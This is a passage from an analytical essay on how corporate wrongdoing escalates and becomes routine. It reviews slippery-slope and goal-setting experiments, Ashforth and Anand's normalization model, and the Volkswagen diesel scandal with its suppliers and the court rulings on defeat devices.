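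The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because every extra step gives people another chance to refuse. Suppose 30% of a department would agree to a serious fraud if a manager proposed it outright. If the manager instead gets there in ten steps and loses 5% of the remaining staff at each, about 60% remain at the end. If each step loses 20%, only about 11% remain. The two approaches bring the same number of people to the fraud when each step loses about 11%. So the question is whether taking one step makes people sufficiently less likely to refuse the next.

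### Why one step might make the next easier

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, which differ in how aware people are of their own wrongdoing. If the reference point shifts, people lose sight of the original standard and sincerely see little wrong with the latest step. Self-justification can work even on people who still remember that standard. An engineer who has excused a small deception on the grounds that the test is unrealistic can use the same excuse for a bigger one, and rejecting that excuse would mean condemning their own past conduct.

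The sunk cost effect is people's tendency to continue with something because they have already invested in it. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer showed in 1985 that theatregoers who had paid full price for a season ticket went to more plays in the first half of the season than those randomly given a discount. Petrov and colleagues report that later findings have largely supported the effect for money. An engineer who has spent two years on an engine that can pass its test only by cheating may carry on for a similar reason, even while regretting the project.

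Finally, repetition may dull the emotional response to wrongdoing. Someone who felt sick after the first lie may feel very little after the twentieth, though they could still tell you that lying is wrong.

These differences matter for prevention. Reminding people of the original standard should help those who have lost sight of it, but an engineer trapped by sunk costs already knows the standard.

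### A reviewer who compares each change with the last

In a hypothetical example of the shifting reference point, a reviewer checks estimates of the money in a jar that holds $10. The reviewer accepts any estimate within 5% of the last one accepted, and each estimate is 40 cents higher than the one before.

| Round | Estimate | Rise since last round | Excess over the true $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | – | 0% |
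| 2 | $10.40 | 4.0% | 4% |
| 3 | $10.80 | 3.8% | 8% |
| 4 | $11.20 | 3.7% | 12% |
| 11 | $14.00 | 2.9% | 40% |

This reviewer approves everything, and the steps look smaller as the error grows. A reviewer who allows 10% above the original $10 would stop the process in round 4. Cutting the steps to 20 cents would delay that until round 7, but the reviewer would still reject any estimate above $11.

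A fixed baseline blocks honest revisions as well as dishonest ones, so an organization needs some way to change it openly, preferably through people who don't benefit from the change. The reviewer must also be able to measure against the baseline. Neither rule helps someone who doesn't hear about a change, like the FAA official who agreed to drop MCAS from the pilots' manual.

The dollar figures come, slightly simplified, from an experiment by Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*. They asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the value of pennies in photographed jars. Approvers earned 4% of each estimate they accepted, but risked a $5 penalty if a random check found it off by more than 10%. For one group, the estimates rose gradually from $10 to $14. The other group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a sudden jump to $14. Over the last six rounds,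 when both groups saw the same inflated figures, the gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%.

In a second study, Gino and Bazerman asked participants for their own estimates after the increase. These averaged $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the abrupt group. If that result were sound, gradual change would have distorted people's judgement a little, but not nearly enough to make them believe the $14 figure, so many would have been approving figures they thought were wrong.

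Neither study is now good evidence. Bazerman wrote in February 2025, on the Many Co-Authors page about who handled the data for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, that a direct replication he took part in had not confirmed the results of a representative study from the paper. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that he never had the raw data and that Gino, whose other work journals have retracted over false data, was involved in collecting the data for all four studies. The arithmetic of the moving baseline is still correct, and the O-ring reviews show that a group of experts can work that way, but the best-known experiment on whether people overlook gradual misconduct in others is no longer reliable.

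### Small requests and small lies

Better evidence that one step leads to another comes from requests that involve no wrongdoing. In a 1966 paper on what they called the foot-in-the-door technique, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser described asking Californian householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Of those approached for the first time, 17% agreed. The figure was 76% among those whom a different person had asked about two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Reviews that pooled later experiments found a much smaller effect on average. The rising voltages in Stanley Milgram's obedience studies may have drawn people in similarly. But a householder who has put up a small sign has nothing to hide and no guilt to get used to, so the foot-in-the-door experiments can't show how people respond to a series of dishonest acts.

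Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, tested that more directly. In one experiment, participants solved problems over three rounds and could cheat for money. For one group, the reward per problem rose from $0.25 in the first round to $2.50 in the last. In that group, 50% cheated in the first round and 60% in the last, according to the researchers' summary quoted in Big Think. A second group could cheat only in the final round, also for $2.50 per problem, and about 30% did.

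That is a large difference, but practice alone might explain it, because the group that faced rising temptation had also had earlier chances to cheat and the other group had had none. A group that could cheat for $2.50 in all three rounds would help to separate the effect of practice from that of rising temptation.

In another experiment, the same researchers had 92 people judge over 50 rounds which side of a box contained more dots, and paid them more for choosing one side. Opportunities to profit from a wrong answer either increased gradually or appeared suddenly in the last five rounds. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, reanalysed the data to count how many ended up giving the better-paid answer every time. In the gradual group 26.1% did, compared with 6.5% in the abrupt group, which works out to 12 people and 3 people.

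Shortly before the end, the participants also answered questions about excuses, such as whether anyone should be accountable for a wrong answer when the dots disappeared so quickly. People in the gradual group accepted more of these excuses, and Reeck and Ariely argue that this partly explains their cheating. However, everyone they counted as a continuous cheater had begun their unbroken run of better-paid answers before answering those questions, so accepting the excuses could have been a result of the cheating.

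### Whether lies grow without a push

Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016) tested whether dishonesty grows when the temptation does not systematically increase. Their participants advised a partner, who was really an actor, on how much money was in a glass jar. In some conditions, participants earned more if the partner guessed too high. Nobody asked them to tell bigger lies over the 60 rounds, and they did not find out how much each lie had earned. Their exaggerations still grew, although Engelmann and Fehr call the increase "small but gradual".

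The advisers' dishonesty grew only when they stood to gain from it. They lied most when a lie benefited both them and their partner, but in a follow-up experiment where only the partner benefited, the lies did not escalate. An engineer who cheats mainly to help a team might therefore cheat a lot from the start without cheating more over time.

Garrett's team also scanned the brains of 25 participants. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, fell as people repeated a lie of a given size, and a larger fall predicted a larger increase in the next lie. This fits with dulled emotion, but the amygdala has other functions and the sample was small. Engelmann and Fehr wanted researchers to measure bodily arousal as well, and to ask participants whether they noticed their standards slipping.

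Lies did not grow in a different task. Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, had 40 people roll a die 90 times under a cup and report the result, with higher numbers paying more. Honest reports would average about 3.5. Theirs averaged 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, so if anything they lied less as time went on. A second experiment with 46 people also found no significant growth, even when the researchers paid for one randomly chosen roll, as Garrett's team had paid for one randomly chosen round. Participants had to memorise letters at the same time and had no partner to mislead, so the study wasn't a direct replication of Garrett's. Still, the results suggest that repetition alone isn't enough to make lies grow.

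In their own experiments, Reeck and Ariely gave 79 people a similar dots task. Those who cheated continuously rated their own behaviour as less accurate and less ethical than the others rated theirs. But when the researchers described continuous cheating in general terms, the two groups disapproved of it about equally. The cheats' standards had apparently not moved, which is some evidence against the idea that people's reference point shifts. It fits better with the idea that they make excuses or that their emotions dull.

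Half of the participants saw a running total of their earnings, and 45% of them became continuous cheats. The other half saw how often they had chosen each side, and 10.3% of them did. A count of choices lets people see the whole pattern instead of only the latest choice, much as a fixed baseline does for a reviewer. The experiment was small, and Ariely, a co-author of the retracted study of honesty declarations, also co-wrote Garrett's paper, so independent replications of this experiment and Garrett's would be especially valuable.

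### When people prefer one large bribe

Nils Köbis and colleagues (2017) found the opposite with bribery. In their first experiment, 86 students played the heads of construction companies bidding for a public project, according to Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*. One group could invite the official to a banquet and later offer a private holiday, while the other could offer the holiday straight away. Jewish Business News reported that the banquet gave the bidder an advantage in a quarter of the remaining rounds, that the holiday gave one in all of them, and that the total cost was the same either way.

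Players were more likely to commit severe bribery when they could do it in one step than when they built up to it gradually. This held across four experiments, and neither the size of the payoffs nor how people judged the acts explained it. According to PsyPost, Köbis suggested that people might be reluctant to act corruptly repeatedly, especially in quick succession, and might prefer to take the whole benefit in a single act.

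This makes sense if people feel equally guilty about each corrupt act, whatever its size. Suppose winning the contract is worth 30 points to a player and the guilt from any bribe feels like losing 20. Winning with one bribe leaves the player 10 points ahead, but winning with two leaves them 10 points behind. The player would therefore be tempted by a single large bribe but not by two smaller ones.

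The same reasoning may reconcile Köbis's result with the findings on small lies. Misjudging a jar or a cluster of dots is easy to excuse as an honest error, so the first few lies cause almost no guilt. Buying a banquet for an official who is choosing between bidders is harder to excuse. Small steps may therefore lead people furthest when the early ones are ambiguous, and lose their advantage over large steps when each is plainly wrong. None of these experiments varied only the ambiguity of the early steps, so this is only a plausible reading.

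A shifting reference point may affect auditors and inspectors more than the people doing the cheating. A bidder who offers a bribe knows what they are doing, but an auditor sees only what others submit and may have only last year's accounts for comparison. The 2009 jar experiment seemed to show this effect in observers, but after the failed replication it is a hypothesis.

### What the laboratory leaves out

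None of the cheating experiments tested the claim that refusing the next step means admitting guilt. Participants who stopped cheating did not have to explain themselves to a manager or implicate a colleague, and they had invested only an hour or so, whereas an employee may have invested a career. These added pressures could make small steps lead people much further in a company than in a laboratory. Employees also don't usually choose between a smaller act and a larger one, like the banquet and the holiday. Someone above them decides what to ask for and when, so a preference for a single large act may have little effect on what they do.

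At Volkswagen, the request that drew objections in 2006 was already large. The record doesn't show whether any of the objectors refused to work on the software, but enough people cooperated for the project to succeed without being broken into small steps. Incremental commitment is a more plausible explanation for the steering-wheel check of 2013, when objecting could have meant accusing oneself.

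## How wrongdoing becomes routine and spreads to suppliers and competitors

A fraud that lasts for years depends partly on people who arrive after it has begun. Small steps and sunk costs may explain why the people who began it keep it going, but an engineer who joined Volkswagen's diesel department in 2012 had taken none of the steps that led to the defeat device. If 15% of a department's staff leave every year, only about a fifth of the original members remain after ten years. Their replacements have to learn the practice from someone and decide to put up with it.

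In *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003), the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand define corruption as the misuse of authority for the gain of a person, a unit or the organization itself, which includes fraud that benefits only the company. In their model, three processes keep corruption going. It becomes part of the organization's routines (institutionalization), employees share excuses for it (rationalization), and newcomers learn to accept it (socialization).

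### From a single act to a routine

Leaders matter most at the start. They can permit the first corrupt act without ordering it or knowing its details, by rewarding good results without asking how staff achieved them. If the act solves a problem and nobody gets into trouble, people remember it and do it again when the problem comes back. Managers then set budgets and targets that assume it will continue, and they divide the work among several people. Eventually staff do it out of habit, without considering whether it is right.

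*Business As Usual*, a University of Arkansas summary of the research, includes an example from Anand. An official at a large American pharmacy noticed that Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, wrongly rejected about 10% of claims and never corrected the mistakes. The official had staff submit every tenth claim twice instead of disputing the rejections. The practice continued after the official left the company, and the person entering the data did not know why every tenth claim needed a duplicate.

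The official reasoned that the pharmacy was taking only what it was owed, and the arithmetic is close. Suppose the pharmacy sends 1,000 claims of equal value, plus 100 duplicates. If Medicare rejects a tenth of both, it pays for 990, slightly less than it owes. But if Medicare then fixes its errors, the same routine brings in payment for 1,100 claims, and the clerk who types in the duplicates can't tell that the pharmacy is now being overpaid.

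### Excuses that belong to the group

The sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described five such excuses in 1957 to explain juvenile delinquency, as *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* recounts. Ashforth and Anand list eight. In the table, the appeal to shareholders resembles Anand's account of the pharmacy official, and the other examples are invented.

| Rationalization | What someone at the pharmacy might say |
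|---|---|
| Legality | "No rule says we can't send a claim twice." |
| Denial of responsibility | "That's the procedure they gave me." |
| Denial of injury | "Medicare will never miss the money." |
| Denial of the victim | "Medicare brought this on itself." |
| Social weighting (comparing oneself with others, or discrediting critics) | "Other pharmacies bill for pills they never supplied." |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "Our shareholders shouldn't pay for Medicare's mistakes." |
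| Balancing the ledger | "We do a lot of unpaid work for poor patients." |
| Refocusing attention | "I prefer to think about the people we help." |

Several of these excuses resemble Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement, but Ashforth and Anand focus more on excuses that a group shares. Anand points out that such an excuse can sound absurdly self-serving to outsiders, since it only has to convince the group. A newcomer who hears it from several respected colleagues has some reason to believe it, and may adopt an excuse they would never have come up with alone.

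### How newcomers come to accept it

Ashforth and Anand describe three routes by which newcomers get drawn in:

- In cooptation, rewards change a newcomer's attitude. An engineer whose promotion depends on a launch has a reason to resolve every ambiguous question in the launch's favour, and may not notice doing so.
- In incrementalism, colleagues introduce the corrupt practice in small steps. This probably works best when the early steps are ambiguous.
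- In compromise, people back into corruption while trying in good faith to solve a dilemma. An inspector might leave a fault out of this year's report in exchange for a promise to repair it. If nobody repairs it, next year's honest report would expose the inspector too.

All three work better when the newcomer spends most of their time with people who already take part. According to the University of Arkansas summary, corrupt groups encourage newcomers to identify with veterans and to attribute any misgivings to their own naivety. They may also praise the practice as "aggressive" or "loyal". If a newcomer still resists, colleagues first make remarks meant to persuade them, and later ostracise them so that they leave. Some groups avoid this resistance by recruiting friends and relatives, or people who learned similar habits in another job.

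By the time anyone studies such a group, the people who couldn't accept the practice have left, so those who remain seem more comfortable with it than the average person who worked there.

The three processes support one another. A routine divides the work so that few people see all of it, and the excuse is more believable because everyone follows the routine. Veterans pass the excuse on to newcomers, who later become veterans and repeat it. Aizawa (2019), in *Why Corruptions Become Normalized*, concludes from the model that corruption at this stage is very difficult to stop.

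Ashforth and Anand hold that lasting collective corruption needs all three processes. Socialization is necessary almost by definition, because a fraud can't outlive its founders unless somebody brings in new people. Their claim that newcomers come to accept the practice is less obvious, since newcomers might go along out of fear while still thinking it wrong. Volkswagen's record is too thin to test this. It contains little about how engineers introduced new colleagues to the defeat device, and the supervisor who had evidence destroyed in 2012 is the only newcomer whose reaction is well documented.

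Ashforth and Anand's model also applies where Vaughan's doesn't, because it begins with an act that is already corrupt. Members of an organization can know that outsiders would condemn the act, hide it from them and still feel at ease among themselves. Both accounts use the word "normalization", so the claim that Volkswagen "normalized" cheating could refer to either, but only Ashforth and Anand's is compatible with an instruction not to get caught.

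The participants also needn't behave badly in the rest of their lives. In another article called *Business as usual*, Anand, Ashforth and Mahendra Joshi observe that many employees who knowingly cooperated in recent corporate frauds were caring parents who gave to charity.

### A company where lying was part of the job

Researchers struggle to observe how people are socialized into a criminal scheme, because the participants keep it secret. Jenkins and Delbridge (2017), in *Trusted to Deceive*, came across a legal equivalent by accident while studying a British call centre they call VoiceTel. Its receptionists answered the phone for other businesses while pretending to sit in those businesses' offices. A receptionist might tell a caller that the person they wanted had just gone to make a cup of tea, when the receptionist was miles away and had no idea whether this was true.

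The researchers interviewed 66 people, including 48 receptionists, of whom 30 talked about lying as part of their work. Most employees had found lying strange and demanding at first, but they became good at it and many came to enjoy it. They justified it to themselves as loyalty to clients and good customer service, and thought it didn't harm callers.

VoiceTel's owners concealed the arrangement from callers as a business strategy, but they let each receptionist agree with clients how far to go. They did not write the lies or force anyone to tell them. They also treated staff unusually well, with interest-free loans and nights out, and one receptionist said she didn't want to let them down. The owners' culture and the receptionists' own inventiveness both contributed to the deception, whereas corruption is usually pictured as the work of a deviant group hidden within a larger organization.

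The study shows that people can learn to lie at work without threats and take pride in doing it well. It is less clear how much of this was learning rather than selection, because VoiceTel had stopped advertising and recruited through its staff, who earned £250 for a successful recommendation. Applicants also watched receptionists at work, so anyone who hated the idea could withdraw before starting. The lies were legal and mostly trivial, and Jenkins and Delbridge are careful not to equate them with corruption.

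Other researchers have extended the model to bystanders, who take no part in corruption but come to tolerate it. Bystanders matter because they usually far outnumber participants in a large company. A quality inspector who has seen three complaints change nothing may stop complaining without accepting any excuse for the practice, but to a newcomer that silence looks like approval.

### IAV, the contractor that helped write the software

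*The Normalization of Corruption* (Nelson, 2016) draws on law, management and behavioural ethics to explain how wrongdoing spreads within companies and across whole industries. The diesel scandal is a good case for checking whether wrongdoing spreads beyond one company, because other companies helped Volkswagen build its engines.

IAV, a German engineering company, developed part of the software for Volkswagen's American diesel. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *IAV GmbH to Pay $35 Million Criminal Fine in Guilty Plea*, a Volkswagen employee asked an IAV employee in November 2006 to help design the defeat device, and the IAV employee agreed and drew up the documents for the software change.

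By 2008 at the latest, an IAV manager knew what the software was for. He told employees to keep working on it and to send Volkswagen's requests about it through him. Around 335,000 cars sold in the United States contained the software. In December 2018, IAV agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, pay $35 million and serve two years of probation under an outside monitor. Prosecutors limited the fine because a larger one could have put the company out of business.

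The manager's instructions fit Ashforth and Anand's account of how leaders turn an act into a routine. A single request had become ongoing work with its own channel. But the channel may also have been meant to keep other IAV employees from learning about the device. If so, the manager presumably didn't expect everyone at IAV to accept the practice.

IAV is also a weak example of spread between independent companies, because Volkswagen owned half of it and was an important customer. In the published account, Volkswagen asked and IAV agreed, and nothing suggests that an IAV engineer had to accept Volkswagen's excuses first.

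### How cheating can look like a customer's specification

Suppliers of engine software have an excuse that a carmaker's own staff lack. They typically provide a computer and a set of functions with adjustable values, and the carmaker chooses the values for a particular car. This choice, called calibration, can determine whether a function is legitimate. In the English High Court judgment *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, Cockerill (2026) gives the example of choosing the temperature at which software weakens the emission controls or turns them off.

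A carmaker might ask an engineer at a supplier for a function that responds to air temperature and the time since the engine started. Both are reasonable inputs, since a cold engine needs different settings. The engineer would check that the code meets the written requirement and deliver it. Months later, somebody at the carmaker could choose values that make the function run for exactly as long as an emissions test. Even a function that recognises test rollers can have a proper use, because a car's stability control may otherwise react badly when only two wheels are turning.

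In such an arrangement, the carmaker applies for permission to sell the car and answers for its emissions, so the supplier's staff can regard legality as the customer's business. Sometimes they would be right, but the same reasoning can also give an excuse to someone who has begun to suspect the truth and prefers not to ask. The two cases differ in whether the engineer knew how the customer would use the function. The IAV employee approached in 2006 knew, because the request was for help with a defeat device.

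In 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, €90 million for negligently failing to supervise its staff. Since 2008 Bosch had delivered about 17 million of these computers to several carmakers, with software that contained some illegal functions. The prosecutors found, however, that the initiative for those functions had come from the carmakers' employees. In 2024 prosecutors in Hanover fined another supplier, Continental, €100 million on the same legal ground, over its former engine-control business.

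These fines don't establish that either company's leaders knew about the cheating. German courts cannot convict a company of a crime, but authorities can fine it when managers fail to supervise staff and someone commits an offence that proper supervision would have prevented or made much harder. The fine can recover profits as well as impose a penalty, and the penalty made up only €2 million of Bosch's fine. Leaders found negligent may have permitted wrongdoing by not looking, as Ashforth and Anand suggest they can, or may simply have been careless.

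There is some evidence that people at Bosch saw the software as more than a customer's specification to meet. Lawyers for American car owners alleged that in June 2008 Bosch asked Volkswagen to cover any liability arising from the software, and used the term "defeat device" in the request. Bosch settled the lawsuit in 2017 for $327.5 million without accepting the allegations. If they are true, someone at Bosch recognised the legal danger and tried to make Volkswagen bear it, without coming to see the software as acceptable. None of Ashforth and Anand's three routes describes this well, because a commercial contract can secure a supplier's cooperation without changing anybody's attitude.

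### Whether competitors learned to cheat from one another

Fiat Chrysler was one of two other carmakers that reached large settlements in the United States. In 2019 it agreed to pay about $800 million to settle civil claims over roughly 100,000 diesel Jeeps and pickup trucks, but denied any deliberate scheme to cheat. In 2022 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy and accepted about $300 million in further penalties. The subsidiary admitted misleading regulators and calibrating the emission controls to work better in official tests than on the road.

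Daimler, which then owned Mercedes-Benz, agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle allegations by U.S. and Californian authorities that it had not disclosed software affecting the emission controls in about 250,000 diesel vehicles. Daimler denied the allegations, and Mercedes said in 2024 that the U.S. Department of Justice had closed its criminal investigation without charges. The settlement is therefore much weaker evidence of deliberate cheating than Fiat Chrysler's guilty plea.

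Engineers at several companies could have arrived at similar tricks without learning them from one another, because they all faced a predictable test and every way of reducing NOx adds expense, uses more fuel or takes up space in the car. Regulators also examined diesels much more closely after September 2015, so they found things that might have gone unnoticed before.

Comparing the software is one way to tell whether carmakers copied the cheating from one another. If it spread through shared suppliers or engineers who changed jobs, the same device should turn up repeatedly. This is roughly what happened when Volkswagen took the idea from its subsidiary Audi. The devices seem more varied outside the Volkswagen group. In the English litigation, 1.6 million owners sued a long list of carmakers and alleged about 40 kinds of device in the cars that the court examined. Cockerill notes that nobody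 alleged that any of these was the same as Volkswagen's. This variety suggests that carmakers were responding to common pressures more than copying one another.

Acceptance of cheating could still have spread without the code. An engineer who believes that every competitor cheats has a ready excuse, which Ashforth and Anand would call social weighting. And if one company appears to meet the limits with a cheap engine, managers at honest competitors will ask their engineers why they can't do the same. Misconduct at one company could plausibly encourage it at others this way, though neither settlement shows that it did.

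### What counts as a defeat device

Courts disagree about whether much of what the other carmakers did was wrong, and that has to be settled before asking how the practice spread. The EU regulation, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, resembles American law. It defines a defeat device as a design element that reacts to something like temperature and weakens the emission controls in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet.

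Read literally, this covers a lot. Engines return some exhaust gas to the cylinders, which lowers the combustion temperature and reduces NOx but increases soot. Many carmakers reduced this recirculation in cold weather, a practice known as a thermal window. Under the owners' interpretation, a car would have a prohibited device if it cut recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point for a moment at −10°C. Cockerill thought this interpretation came close to condemning every diesel car of the period. But she added that some carmakers' arguments would have let them do almost anything as long as the car passed the test.

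On 10 July 2026 the High Court judge adopted a narrow definition of "defeat device". According to the official summary of *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and be meant to make the emission controls work better when it does. Reducing the controls' effectiveness on the road is not enough. One point in favour of this reading is that both sides agreed the cars did not have to meet the emission limits outside the test.

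Constable (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, a later ruling in the same litigation, gives the number of devices that would have failed under a wider meaning. Combined with the results that Brick Court Chambers (2026), whose barristers acted for Mercedes, reported for each carmaker, his figures show how much depended on the definition:

| Carmaker | Devices alleged | Prohibited under the narrow meaning | Prohibited under the wider meaning |
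|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Peugeot-Citroën | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Renault | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Nissan | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The court also rejected every allegation against Ford, although the High Court summary indicates that the wider meaning would have covered at least one device in Ford's cars. Most of the allegations would have failed even under that meaning, some because the owners hadn't proved that the device made the controls less effective.

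The Mercedes device affected the temperature of the engine's coolant. It operated at the air temperatures and pressures of the official test, and a timer kept it running slightly longer than the test lasted. Mercedes's engineering expert could not explain this credibly. The company removed the device in an update in December 2015, three months after the Volkswagen scandal broke. But the judge doubted whether it had much effect on NOx emissions in the car she examined, according to Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain*.

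Peugeot-Citroën's device split the main injection of fuel in two. The judge accepted that its primary purpose was to reduce noise and soot. But seven conditions for switching it on coincided with the motorway part of the test, and in a road test it ran for one second, so she classed it as a device that recognised the test. A function can have a respectable engineering purpose and still run mainly during the regulator's test, which makes it easier for people who handle only part of it to see nothing wrong.

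### The opposite answer in the European Union

The EU's Court of Justice reads the same words much more strictly. In *GSMB Invest*, a 2022 ruling about a thermal window in Volkswagen cars, it treated temperatures below 15°C as normal in Europe, so software that weakened the emissions controls in such weather was a defeat device. The court also ruled that a carmaker can rely on the exception for devices that protect the engine only if no other technical solution existed when the authorities approved the car, and cannot rely on it for a device that operates during most of the year.

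English courts no longer have to follow EU rulings made after 2020, and Cockerill declined to follow this one. A national court had wrongly told the EU judges that diesel cars had to pass an emissions test at −7°C. The EU judges had also accepted a concession about normal driving conditions that the carmakers in London disputed with extensive evidence. She found nothing in the regulation about devices that operate for most of the year. She also asked whether a carmaker would have to adopt an alternative solution that was "diamond-encrusted" and priced a cheap car out of its market.

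Her criticism of the factual error is strong, but the wider question remains open because the regulation refers to normal use and does not mention recognising a test. One of the owners, quoted by their solicitors Leigh Day, called her definition "overly restrictive". Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) points out that, for now, the law in England and the law in the EU are likely to diverge considerably.

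Whoever eventually wins, experienced judges have disagreed about whether thermal windows were legal, so an engineer who designed one in 2012 could honestly have believed that it was. Such an engineer would have needed no excuse, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole industry's cold-weather settings as corruption that had become routine. But "it's legal" is also the first rationalization on Ashforth and Anand's list, and the claim alone doesn't show whether the engineer believed it.

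A company's disclosures are a better clue than an engineer's own account to whether the engineer thought a design was acceptable. EU rules required carmakers to tell the approval authority how exhaust recirculation worked, including at low temperatures. A company that fully described its thermal window, the temperature range in which recirculation ran normally, was acting as if it thought the design acceptable, while one that left out the awkward parts was acting more like Volkswagen. The High Court's findings don't establish what individual engineers thought, because the judge inferred a device's purpose mainly from how it worked.

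In October 2026 Cockerill refused the owners permission to appeal, leaving them to ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). Constable had already put the damages claims against the other lead carmakers on hold and let the trial against Mercedes go ahead that autumn. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that Mercedes told the court it owed its customers nothing because they had lost nothing. That argument would count as denial of injury if an engineer used it to explain away a device, but it is a proper defence in a damages trial, where the judge has to decide whether it is true.

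## Unrealistic goals and fear of managers

If carmakers arrived at similar tricks without copying one another, they were probably responding to similar pressure. Accounts of pressure at work often treat goal pressure, which comes from a target that staff believe they cannot meet by legitimate means, as the same thing as fear that a manager will punish anyone who says so.

An impossible target doesn't have to lead to fraud. If engineers can safely report that an engine won't pass emissions tests, the company can delay the launch, spend more or drop the project. Fear of managers may keep people quiet, but engineers who can meet the target honestly don't need to fake results. When the target is impossible and employees are afraid to say so, they are left to choose between taking the blame, quitting and cheating.

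Sociologists have a similar idea, strain theory, which goes back to a 1938 article by Robert Merton. He argued that American society taught everyone to want wealth but gave many people no legitimate way to get it. Some turned to crime to get it. Others followed the rules without hope of success, dropped out, or rebelled against both the goal and the rules. A salesperson with an impossible quota might likewise cheat, keep working honestly without hope of meeting it, resign, or campaign against it. The theory therefore predicts more cheating under pressure, but it doesn't predict that most people will cheat, or which people will.

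### What goals do in the laboratory

*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested the effect of a goal without the fear of a manager. In the experiment, 154 students made words from seven letters in seven one-minute rounds. One group only had to do its best. A second had a goal of nine words per round, which about one person in ten had reached in a pilot study. A third had the same goal, and its members earned $2 each time they met it.

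The students then checked their own work while the experimenters were out of the room. They put their words and their claims in separate boxes, but the researchers could match the two using a unique set of letters, without knowing anyone's name.

| Group | Falsely claimed nine words at least once | Falsely claimed nine words in rounds where they had eight |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 15% |
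| Goal of nine words | 22.7% | 34% |
| Goal of nine words, with $2 reward | 30.2% | 48% |

Students with goals overstated their results more often than they understated them, so careless counting doesn't explain the pattern. The difference between the goal group that could earn money and the one that couldn't may be chance, so the goal seems to have mattered even without money. Nobody in the room could punish students for failing, either. But about 70% of the students who could earn money never made a false claim.

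Targets also seem to encourage more cheating than other kinds of performance pay. *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* compared target-based pay with a fixed rate per word and with a tournament. Participants produced about the same number of correct words under all three, but cheated significantly more under the target, probably because the word that reaches the target is worth so much. Someone with eight words gains the full $2 by inventing a ninth, but would gain only 20 cents if paid by the word.

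Later experiments have given mixed results. *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating* (Chao and Larkin, 2017, revised 2026) found that goals alone produced very little cheating. Cheating rose substantially when the researchers compared participants with one another or increased the pay for extra output. An experiment with 159 undergraduates, described in Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, found that more people cheated when they had high goals. But *Undesirable Effects of Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior* (Keith, 2018), which repeated and extended an American experiment with 101 participants, did not find the expected effect on cheating. Keith's participants were spread over six conditions, so she could have missed a moderate effect.

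The type of goal may matter too. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, report that learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance, while outcome goals did more harm when they were difficult. Fritz, González Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Performance Goals and Evaluation Standard on Cheating*, tested another type of goal, looking good. They urged some students to make a very good impression on an aptitude test and offered them up to €5 extra for doing well. This had no consistent effect on cheating across a laboratory and an online experiment with 491 students in total.

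Fear is harder to study, because an experimenter can't threaten a volunteer's career. *The Effects of Contract Framing on Misconduct and Entitlement* comes closest. It compares pay contracts framed as penalties with contracts framed as bonuses. People misreported more under the penalty contract, but the paper's explanation is that they felt the money was already theirs, not that they were afraid.

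In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin reported that 85% of the 40 employees they interviewed had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Their most common worry was that others would think badly of them. So employees may withhold bad news even when managers haven't threatened them, though this kind of silence is very different from taking part in a fraud.

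### The dispute over "Goals Gone Wild"

Two of the researchers behind the 2004 experiment later co-wrote a paper with examples from real companies. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) compares goals to a strong medicine that should carry a warning label. In the early 1990s, the retailer Sears gave its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they charged customers for unnecessary repairs. Employees of MiniScribe, a disk-drive maker, shipped bricks to customers to meet a shipping target.

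Another of their examples was the Ford Pinto, which had to weigh under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. But they also repeated a story that Lee and Ermann had disputed ten years earlier, in which Ford's executives found it cheaper to pay for deaths than to fix the car.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had spent decades showing that specific, difficult goals improve performance, accused the critics of relying on anecdotes. The exchange became unusually rude. CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild* quotes Locke and Latham describing the critics as "reporters with an axe to grind". They also asked whether the 2004 experiment's finding was typical.

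Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, replied that it was not typical, and that this was their point. Most experiments on goals had given participants no chance to cheat, so they could not have found any cheating. This is a good defence of the experimental evidence, but it doesn't defend the anecdotes, which all come from companies where something went wrong.

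### Companies with and without scandals

Reader and Gillespie avoided this problem in *Investigating the role of organizational culture in corporate scandals* by starting with large European companies whether or not they had had a scandal. They took 71,830 reviews that employees of 218 companies had posted on the website Glassdoor in 2016 and 2017, and used software to score how close the language was in meaning to words such as "targets", "pressured", "bonus" and "ruthless". They then searched the news from January 2018 to June 2020 and found scandals at 48 of the companies.

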